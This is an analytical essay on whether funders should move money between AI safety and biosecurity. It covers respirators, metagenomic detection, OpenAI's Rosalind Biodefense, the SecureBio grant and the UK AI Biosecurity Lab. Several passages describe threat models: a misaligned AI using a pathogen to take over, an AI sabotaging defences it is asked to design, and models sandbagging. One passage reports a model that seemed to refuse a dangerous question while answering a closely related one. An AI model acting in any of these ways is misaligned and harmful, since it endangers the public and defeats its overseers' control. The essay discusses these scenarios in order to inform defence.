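A misaligned AI trying to take power by force would need a way to kill or disable people, and it might choose a pathogen. Respirators and filtered buildings work the same way no matter who released the pathogen, so funding them to protect against terrorists also gives some protection against AI.

Ajeya Cotra had conceded to Eli Lifland that her comparison of the two risks left out this protection. But she didn't think the omission was "a giant skew", because bioweapons are only one path to an AI takeover.

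Suppose, using invented values, that AI risk is 25%, a tenth of that risk involves biology, and biodefence would prevent a fifth of that tenth. Biodefence would then reduce AI risk by 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.5 percentage points. Halving a 2% risk from human attacks and accidents, as Snyder-Beattie's team hopes to do, would reduce risk by one percentage point.

The 0.5 is too high, because an AI that can't succeed with a pathogen may try something else, so the table discounts it. The last column adjusts the earlier break-even calculation, in which biosecurity had to be 2.3 times as tractable as AI safety to merit the next dollar.

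| Share of blocked AIs that succeed another way | AI risk removed | Increase in the value of biodefence | How many times as tractable biosecurity must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 points | 50% | 1.5 |
| Half | 0.25 points | 25% | 1.8 |
| Nine in ten | 0.05 points | 5% | 2.2 |

Even the first row changes the comparison by less than the threefold range in the biological estimate itself, so Cotra's "not giant" looks right.

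The overlap matters far more to somebody who worries about AI but doubts that people could cause extinction with a pathogen. If that risk is 0.01%, as the tournament's superforecasters thought, halving it removes only 0.005 points. With AI risk still at 25%, the middle row removes fifty times as much, and nearly the whole existential case for masks becomes a case about AI. (The superforecasters put extinction from AI at only 0.38%. On that figure the middle row removes about 0.004 points, and masks do little against either risk.)

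### How easily could an AI go around the defences?

The size of the discount was at issue in a 2025 debate about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI wins the trust of its developer and the American government, then kills humanity with a bioweapon. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thought the AI was unlikely to kill everyone so easily, and saw value in defences that fall well short of complete success. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

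In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, and that reality would probably be messier than the scenario he helped write. But he expects that by then one group of AIs would be so far ahead that it could think of a plan nobody had prepared for, or sabotage the countermeasures. Abram Demski added that all the best AIs in the scenario are allied, so people would be asking the attacker to design their defences.

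Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that human experts could list the best defences themselves and get suspicious if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo replied that people would never agree on whether an omission was sabotage or an ordinary difference of opinion.

Sabotage mainly threatens defences that people ask an AI to build late, and is much less of a threat to a rubber mask that a factory made in 2027 and a nurse keeps at home. This is a reason to buy simple equipment early rather than wait for something better that an AI designs. The other half of Kokotajlo's objection still applies, since an AI would know about the masks and could plan around them. Against an AI that outthinks everyone, even the nine-in-ten row may be too optimistic. For a weaker system that has to act quickly with few options, the middle row seems defensible.

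### Evaluations and safeguards

AI safety researchers can also lower biological risk by working on AI models. For this kind of work, Coefficient Giving mainly wanted evaluations credible enough that a bad result would force somebody to act, and safeguards that still hold as AI gets better at writing code. The call suggests "rule-in" tests, which would look for positive evidence that a model can help experts with dangerous new work. It also suggests an organisation that regularly tries to get past AI companies' safeguards to see whether a well-funded group could.

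Developers seem to use work like this. SecureBio says all the frontier developers have cited its evaluations when releasing major models, but it calls the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes tests in which sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Developers therefore combine safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring. If three layers each stopped half of all attackers independently, one attacker in eight would get through. Real layers often share weaknesses, so more would probably get through in practice.

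Some useful layers of defense lie outside the AI model. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that the danger also depends on users' expertise and intent and on their access to laboratories and materials. RAND takes a similarly broad view in an August report on AI-enabled bioweapons. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes the report's nine strategies as work for governments, scientists and public health bodies as well as technology companies. AI safety researchers are well placed to do only some of this work.

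### Research on biological AI models

Biological AI models learn from proteins, genomes or cells instead of text. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) describes one that improved antibodies against new COVID-19 variants by up to 37-fold, and another that designed viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 285 virus designs that scientists made in the laboratory, 16 worked. People could use the same abilities to cause harm.

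Aharony argues that few people have measured the security-relevant capabilities of these biological models. Catalogues list each model's size and whether anyone can download it, but size is a poor guide to capability because larger models don't consistently outperform smaller ones.

One open question that matters for policy is whether a model that never sees data from dangerous organisms could still learn the relevant abilities from data on their distant relatives. If so, restricting the data would hamper scientists without reducing the risk much, but if not, a narrow restriction could lower the risk without affecting most research. Researchers could test this, preferably with harmless stand-ins.

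Aharony says it's unclear how much work there is. One experiment might show that the gap doesn't exist, a few researchers might close it within a year, or it might need a whole subfield. General-purpose AI could make the specialised models obsolete, and the real barrier may be laboratory skill. Some results would also be too dangerous to publish. Given this uncertainty, a funder should probably pay for a few researchers first and expand only if they find something.

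AI safety researchers already have many of the necessary skills. They design evaluations, look for ways around safeguards, train classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests) and study how abilities change as models grow. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), predicts that AI coding agents that speed up work on language models will also speed up work on biological models, since both are "fundamentally ML engineering tasks". For the same reason, human engineers who work on language models should be able to work on biological ones too.

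Machine learning experience doesn't teach these engineers to judge whether a model's output is biologically sound, so they need to work with biologists. People with both skills are rare, and Aharony says they are either still training at universities or earning large salaries in industry. Still, some biosecurity work now requires a machine learning background, whereas in 2017 Claire Zabel had never seen anyone try to move from machine learning to biosecurity.

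### Openly released models

Safeguards work best when a model stays on its developer's own computers, where the developer can monitor users and cut them off. If the developer releases the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can run an unmonitored copy, and retraining may remove its safeguards. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises evidence that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and to trace.

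The problem is worst for biological models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those (about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools) were fully open source.

Aharony writes that academic laboratories build most biological models and that academics may resist keeping them closed. But academics may also adopt a culture of responsibility more readily than companies do, so persuasion is worth trying.

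The best general-purpose models, by contrast, are mostly closed. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* estimates that open models lag them by less than a year, so even a perfect safeguard on a closed model keeps a given ability out of reach for only about that long. The delay is most useful if people use it to build defences that don't depend on controlling AI, such as masks. In its call, Coefficient Giving also requests research on how fast open models are catching up in biology, where the lag could differ from the general estimate.

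### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense

AI can also help the people who build defences. In May 2026 OpenAI began giving outside teams sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research, so they can develop tools against pandemics. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also announces access for selected American and allied government bodies. *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from teams that already have a defensive tool and teams still developing one.

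The first partners work on different defences. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model in software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wants to combine the model with supercomputing and laboratory tests to find better medicines. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, is applying the model to its plan for producing a vaccine within 100 days. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that this includes work on an Ebola strain with no licensed vaccine, then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

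These were all plans or early trials, and OpenAI has an interest in describing them favourably. Its plan from the following month, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials, factories and public trust, none of which a better model supplies. OpenAI wants to measure both how much its models help defenders and how much they could help attackers, and this comparison would be very useful to funders if OpenAI published the results. The plan also includes respirators and clean air, though it doesn't explain how AI would speed up their delivery.

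Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Buterin's essay, doubted that defensive AI would stay ahead of harmful AI, because people rarely build defences in advance. OpenAI's record partly supports his view. The company first treated a model as highly capable in biology in July 2025 but did not launch Rosalind Biodefense until ten months later.

The programme could add some risk too, because each new user might misuse the model or let somebody else in. OpenAI approves users, can withdraw access, and does not allow dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful. But in October it extended sponsored access to eligible university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*).

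Rosalind Biodefense mainly lowers biological risk and does little about misaligned AI, except where the AI would use a pathogen as a weapon. It also makes biodefence more dependent on AI safety. If laboratories use an AI to screen DNA orders, the screening is only as trustworthy as the AI, and Demski's worry about sabotage applies. Research on detecting when a model deliberately underperforms would then also protect the DNA supply.

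### Accidents

Most discussion of AI and biology concerns deliberate attacks. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues for more attention to biosafety, which means managing accidents and errors. Laboratory accidents have a long, well-documented history in both legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, so accidents may rise even if nobody intends harm. If AI tripled the number of risky experiments, laboratories would have to cut the accident rate per experiment by two-thirds to keep the number of accidents the same.

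GovAI is particularly concerned about "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials at the edge of the usual rules. It proposes four first steps:

- AI developers would require proof of good biosafety before giving anyone access to the riskiest biological models.
- A central registry would collect accidents and near misses in work that uses AI.
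- Insurers, grantmakers and investors would check biosafety standards before committing money.
- Self-driving laboratories, where machines run the experiments, would have containment standards and rules for when to stop and wait for human review.

The university laboratories now applying for GPT-Rosalind would be a convenient place to try the first of these. The last might also hinder a misaligned AI, which would need to use someone's laboratory to make a pathogen and would find that harder if the laboratory stopped for human review. Much of this work involves writing standards and negotiating with insurers, so it suits generalists better than most of the model research does.

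Accidents are usually far less severe than a successful attack, and GovAI doesn't propose biosafety as a substitute for measures against the worst catastrophes. A funder concerned only with extinction should care about accidents mainly when a single accident could be disastrous. Mirror bacteria are the clearest case, because well-meaning scientists are the people most likely to make them.

### Where the choice remains

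A project that lowers both risks can still do less good than one that lowers only one of them. Take the machine-learning researcher from the earlier example, who produces six units of work a year, worth 3 points each in AI safety or 1 point each in biosecurity. Suppose he moves to evaluating biological models and stays just as productive. If half of his work also helps with other dangers from AI, he does 6 points of good through biosecurity and 9 through AI safety. That total of 15 is less than the 18 he would have done by staying in AI safety. Two-thirds of his work would have to help with those other dangers for the move to do as much good as staying.

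Evaluations and model safeguards also compete with alignment for scarce researchers. Funding more of them therefore replaces the choice between AI safety and biosecurity with a choice between projects within AI safety. Moving to this work is easiest to justify for researchers who already test models for dangerous abilities, since most of their methods should carry over, and hardest for those making good progress on alignment.

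Funding masks and clean air uses money that could have gone to AI safety, but the work needs engineers, manufacturers and logistics staff, few of whom would otherwise do alignment research. A funder who has plenty of money but is short of researchers can therefore expand physical biodefence with little effect on AI safety research. A funder who is short of money still has to compare biodefence with AI safety. By the calculations above, protection against a misaligned AI adds between 5% and 50% to the value of the masks.

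## The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio and the arrival of new money

A funder who can't afford both fields might leave biodefence to a richer one, such as the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In August 2026 the foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million for its system to detect new pathogens. That is about five times the $3.43 million Open Philanthropy once granted for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which does this kind of monitoring. It is also more than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to all of biosecurity in 2025.

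### Finding a pathogen that nobody is looking for

SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which doesn't depend on a list of known pathogens. Technicians extract the DNA and RNA from sewage or nasal swabs, and a machine reads millions or billions of short fragments, usually from both ends, which gives one "read pair" per fragment. Software flags sequences that seem new or engineered, and an AI system helps analyse them.

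A new virus would make up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so the chance of detecting it depends heavily on how many read pairs a laboratory sequences. If one read pair in ten billion came from the virus (an invented figure), a laboratory that read eight billion a week would miss it in almost half of all weeks. At 80 billion a week, it would get about eight viral read pairs on average and would almost never miss the virus.

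SecureBio's targets for the next year include sequencing 80 billion read pairs a week, collecting nasal swabs in three more cities, and cutting the time between taking a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three. Most of the extra speed should come from operational changes, such as faster transport and automated sample preparation. The extra sequencing mainly requires money. The laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but does far fewer because the disposable supplies are expensive, so funders can expand this work without first finding a founder.

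The speed target matters most when infections spread quickly. In the earlier example, in which infections double every three days, detection at 1% would give about 17 days' warning before half the population is infected if results were instant. A fourteen-day turnaround leaves about three days of warning, while a three-day turnaround leaves about fourteen. If infections double every month instead, cutting the turnaround from fourteen days to three raises the warning only from about 155 days to 166, and extra sequencing would help much more than faster results.

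Nobody yet knows whether SecureBio will meet these targets. It plans to check whether the system misses any entire class of virus, and to pay outside consultants to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit. A later funder would learn more from either check than from the number of read pairs.

SecureBio says that a system able to protect a whole country would take significantly more money and effort, but it gives no figure. Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that the detection part of the four pillars programme would cost less than about $100 million a year. At $100 million, the grant would cover about a sixth of one year. A national system would also need many more collection sites and an agreed plan for responding to an alarm, because quick detection is of little use if officials take weeks to believe the result. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that health authorities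 often identify threats only after they have begun to spread, and calls for monitoring that shortens the time to a coordinated response.

### What else the foundation plans to fund

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's work on AI risks, which is called AI Resilience. His *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out plans for four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. By mid-2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across these areas. It doesn't seem to have published a full list, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money is for biosecurity or whether the total includes the SecureBio grant.

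If the foundation split $130 million equally four ways, biosecurity and model safety would get $32.5 million each. That is half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 biosecurity budget but less than a tenth of its AI safety budget, so even an equal split would increase biosecurity funding by a larger proportion.

The foundation's larger pledges are not earmarked for biosecurity. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it expects to invest more than $1 billion over a year across life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes. It has also pledged $25 billion to AI resilience and life sciences together, without a schedule. Most of its life-science grants so far have little to do with engineered pandemics. It announced $100 million in April, with Alzheimer's disease as a main target, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced a further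 $125 million or more for scientific datasets.

The foundation also has a short grantmaking record. According to the Observer, it gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, so $1 billion in a year would be more than a hundredfold increase. It could probably spend that much by making very large grants, but it will need people to choose them. It has already hired Jacob Trefethen, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, to lead its life-science programme. Some of the grantmakers it hires may come from the funders that biosecurity already depends on, so the new money won't necessarily increase the number of grantmakers in the field.

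Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now thinks it is "only one part of the puzzle". This is hard to dispute as a claim about risk, since an aligned model can help a malicious user, and a company that aligns its own models doesn't control anyone else's. But it doesn't establish where the next dollar would do the most good, because alignment could be one part of the puzzle and still deserve most of the money.

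An AI developer's foundation also has an interest in this view, because resilience work mostly requires the rest of society to adapt, while model safety requires the developer to change its product. Zaremba does want independent institutions to test models, and in September the OpenAI Foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board, but neither fact shows how the foundation will divide the money.

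### Can SecureBio still criticise OpenAI?

SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risk. The employee who began the grant talks has publicly discussed the possible conflict of interest. When he first told colleagues about his contact with OpenAI, they mainly responded that the company could start by not making models that could help attackers. He sympathised, but thought other developers would push ahead even if OpenAI stopped, so the world needed better defences anyway.

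SecureBio has tried to separate the two kinds of work. Its AI team has its own leadership and budget, SecureBio can spend the grant only on detection, and the terms don't limit what any of its staff may publish. The employee admits that this doesn't remove the AI team's incentive to go easy on OpenAI to help colleagues get another grant. The foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in the company, and the two boards are almost identical.

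His best evidence that this hasn't happened is from April 2026, when the grant was still undecided. The AI team tested GPT-5.5 and published several concerns. The most serious was that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave much of the answer by solving a closely related one. A team trying to please OpenAI would probably not have published this.

That is good evidence, but it is one case, and readers can't see whether the team softened or left out anything else. The incentive may also be stronger now that the money is real. If a harsh evaluation lowered the chance of a second $17.2 million grant by five percentage points, the expected loss would be $860,000, and staff could be aware of that without anyone mentioning it. The employee worries less about an explicit demand than about evaluations slowly becoming more generous. He says he would resign if he couldn't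 stop OpenAI from using the grant to put pressure on the AI team, but a threat to resign does little to prevent a change that nobody notices.

He also points out that the conflict of interest predates the grant. Developers usually pay for SecureBio's evaluations of their models, and OpenAI paid for the one in April. This makes the grant look less unusual but doesn't make it harmless, because an evaluator that already depends on a company for fees becomes more dependent when the company's foundation funds another part of the organisation.

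A better safeguard would be a second group, with no money from developers, that tests some of the same models, so that people would notice if SecureBio's results were consistently more favorable. OpenAI's new outside evaluators probably won't fill this role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get deep access to the company's systems, but the work it describes concerns alignment, monitoring and training, not biology. The four also need OpenAI's permission for that access.

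Some funding is independent of AI developers. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces a grant for research on how well AI test scores predict real laboratory ability, a question the laboratory trial with novices left open. Developers have a direct interest in the answer, so it would be better if they were not the only ones paying for the research.

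### Would better defences weaken safeguards?

The employee also worries that developers might relax their own safeguards if they think outside defences have improved. Economists know this pattern from other kinds of protection, where people who feel safer take more risks.

He thinks the effect is real but small. Developers also invest in safeguards because they fear lawsuits, new rules and a bad reputation, and because many of their staff care about the harm. Earlier warning would reduce the damage from only some attacks, so it gives developers little excuse to weaken their safeguards. He adds that if weaker safeguards did outweigh the benefits of defence, people could make the world safer by visibly making it more dangerous to frighten others into acting, which he thinks would be a terrible idea.

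This last argument counts against the claim that defence does no good at all, but developers could still offset part of the benefit by loosening safeguards. If detection removed 10% of biological risk, an 11% rise in the underlying risk from looser safeguards would cancel the whole gain. A 3% rise would cut the total reduction to 7.3%, losing roughly a quarter of the gain. If every biodefence project lost that much, biodefence would compare less well with AI safety. At the midpoints of Ajeya Cotra's risk estimates and 2025 budgets, biosecurity would have to be about 3.2 times as tractable as AI safety, instead of 2.3 times.

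Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but developers already connect outside defences with their own releases. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that when the British government announced a biosecurity laboratory in October, Matt Clifford of Anthropic said it would "contribute to the safe deployment of AI across industry and society". He may have meant only that society will be safer. But a company that uses an outside laboratory as part of its case for releasing a model should have to say how much protection it expects from that laboratory, and by when. SecureBio's tests could help, because a published detection rate is harder to exaggerate than a general claim that defences are improving.

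### Political cover

He worries most that OpenAI might use the grant to deflect criticism, even though the foundation made it. If politicians and journalists accepted the grant as a sign of responsibility, the company might avoid costly changes that would do more to reduce risk. He asks people to keep pressing all frontier developers to slow down, and says regulation matters even more because no company wants to slow down alone.

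This is an honest answer, but it leaves the work to other people, who have rich opponents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, more than the foundation's grant to SecureBio, to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group is spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money personally, and its executives have publicly called for federal safety rules.

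So far, the grant doesn't seem to have protected OpenAI much from legal or political pressure. ITPro reports that California has since sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its AI agents. Political pressure also helped produce the agreements with outside evaluators. A grant of $17.2 million may be too small to change anyone's mind about a company of this size. Several billion dollars might change some minds, particularly if many of the experts politicians consult had received some of it.

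### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Governments and other developers are also putting resources into the field. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an independent, non-profit AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million (about $134 million) of public money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing, model credits and access through Rosalind Biodefense, its programme for defenders, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Neither company appears to have announced a larger commitment to the lab since.

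Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. The companies set the price of their own credits, and serving the models may cost them much less. If it costs a third as much, £200 million of help costs them about £67 million. The credits are useful only to people with a suitable project, and they can't pay for a nurse to collect swabs or a factory to make masks. The government hadn't named a director, a site or a start date, or said how many years the £100 million must last.

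Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that OpenAI itself also shared $1 million among 14 organisations, one of which will work on sharing information about AI biothreats across borders. Each organisation can also receive up to $1 million in credits, so the credits could be worth fourteen times the cash.

The lab will start with early detection and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and treatments. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports another £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Biosecurity therefore got more new public money than the institute, the reverse of the pattern among private funders. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* also describes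 a billion-pound investment, ten times the public money for the lab, in ordinary biosecurity facilities that work on deliberate, accidental and natural outbreaks.

The Cabinet Office wants philanthropists to contribute to the lab as well. They should probably wait until it has a director and a budget. Joining early may give them more influence over its plans, but the lab already has £100 million and plenty of computing power, and its first tasks don't include masks or clean air.

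### When a new funder pays for detection

A funder who had planned to support SecureBio's detection work now has to decide whether to continue. In a hypothetical example, Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, had planned to match Open Philanthropy's old grant with another $3.43 million for detection before the OpenAI Foundation offered $17.2 million. The table shows how much the new grant changes funding for each kind of work, in millions of dollars, depending on what the existing funder does next.

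| Existing funder's decision | Detection | Respirators | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its detection grant | +17.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spends the money on respirators | +13.8 | +3.4 | 0 |
| Spends the money on AI safety | +13.8 | 0 | +3.4 |

If the existing funder moves its grant, a fifth of the new money in effect pays for something other than detection, which can be a good result. At $10 each, $3.43 million would buy 343,000 respirators. Some existing organisations could also use the money. *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* names ProEquip, which works on stockpiling masks for critical workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment, far-UVC and glycol vapours.

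The logarithmic model gives a rough estimate of the gain from moving the grant. Adding $3.43 million to a detection budget of $17.2 million raises the budget's logarithm by 0.18, while adding it to a respirator budget of $10 million raises that budget's logarithm by 0.29. If the two kinds of work are equally important and tractable, the grant does about 1.6 times as much good in respirators as in detection.

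Early warning and masks also make each other more useful, so the new money for detection may increase the value of further spending on respirators, even though it makes further spending on detection less valuable.

Moving the whole grant carries a risk that isn't in the model. SecureBio's detection team would depend more heavily on a single donor, the OpenAI Foundation, whose company the team's colleagues evaluate. SecureBio's plan also covers only a year. If the foundation then lost interest, the team might have to shrink before another funder could return. A sensible compromise would be to keep a small grant in place, promise to review it before the year ends, and move the rest. The two funders would also have to share their plans. Otherwise each might leave a gap for the other to fill, or both might pay for the same machines.

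### Does this weaken the case for moving AI safety money?

The new money somewhat weakens the case for shifting effort to biosecurity. If Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants reach about $225 million in 2026, as estimated earlier, the SecureBio grant adds 8%. If the British lab spends its £100 million evenly over four years, it adds another $34 million a year. Together they raise the total to about $276 million. In the logarithmic model, the next dollar spent on biosecurity then does 18% less good. At the midpoints of Cotra's risk estimates, and with AI safety spending at $1 billion, biosecurity would have to be about 3.4 times as tractable as AI safety, up from 2.8, for the next dollar to do as much good there.

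The new money announced so far is mostly for detection, medicines and AI tools, so an AI safety funder has less reason than before to move money into those areas. The case for funding respirators, improvised air filters or a trial of masks in real workplaces is about as strong as it was. But biosecurity funders can now pay for more of that work by moving money out of detection, without taking anything from AI safety.

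AI safety may soon be less neglected too, if Anthropic's staff and shareholders give as much as people expect. A funder should compare how much funding both fields will have by the time its own grant is spent. Only some of the biosecurity money has arrived so far.

Hiring is a separate problem. The British lab wants leading technical staff from industry and universities. If it hires people away from SecureBio or from groups that test models, the field's budget will grow faster than its output. The case for training more people, or for moving well-suited people into the field, gets stronger as the money arrives.

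### What developer-linked donors are unlikely to fund

AI developers and their investment arms have most visibly backed biological work that uses AI as a tool. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Valthos, which raised $30 million for software that characterises biological threats and helps update medicines, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* describes more than 15 partnerships that use AI to prevent, detect or respond to outbreaks. These projects may be very good, but they also give the companies new uses for their models.

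Masks and clean air have no such link. Still, Zaremba names both as priorities, and a developer has no reason to oppose them, so the foundation may yet pay for a large stockpile. Other donors would be wrong to assume that it won't, or to stop funding this work because of one sentence in a plan.

Work that could cost a developer money or delay a release is a different matter. In biosecurity this includes:

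- campaigns for laws that restrict access to powerful biological models
- repeated attempts to get past named companies' safeguards, with the results published even when they are embarrassing
- new laboratory trials that might show a model has crossed a threshold

Developers do pay for some testing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. But a company that commissions a test can usually influence which questions it covers, how long it lasts and whether there is another one next year.

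In AI safety, technical research is the easiest work for these donors to support. In 2024 the OpenAI Foundation gave $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning very capable systems, the Observer reports. Better alignment methods help the company as well as the public. Donors whose wealth is in OpenAI or Anthropic shares have much less reason to support groups that want binding limits on training, help employees expose wrongdoing, or argue that developers should be liable for harm. Some will support them anyway. American charities face legal limits on lobbying and can't back candidates at all, so a lack of political grants wouldn't prove that a donor had a conflict of interest.

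Some of an independent funder's AI safety grants are therefore easier to replace than others. If the funder withdraws, a developer-linked donor may well pay for a popular line of alignment research, but perhaps nobody will pay for a group that investigates developers. A funder who wants to move money to biosecurity should look first at the alignment grants that other donors have already offered to take on, and keep funding critics of the industry.
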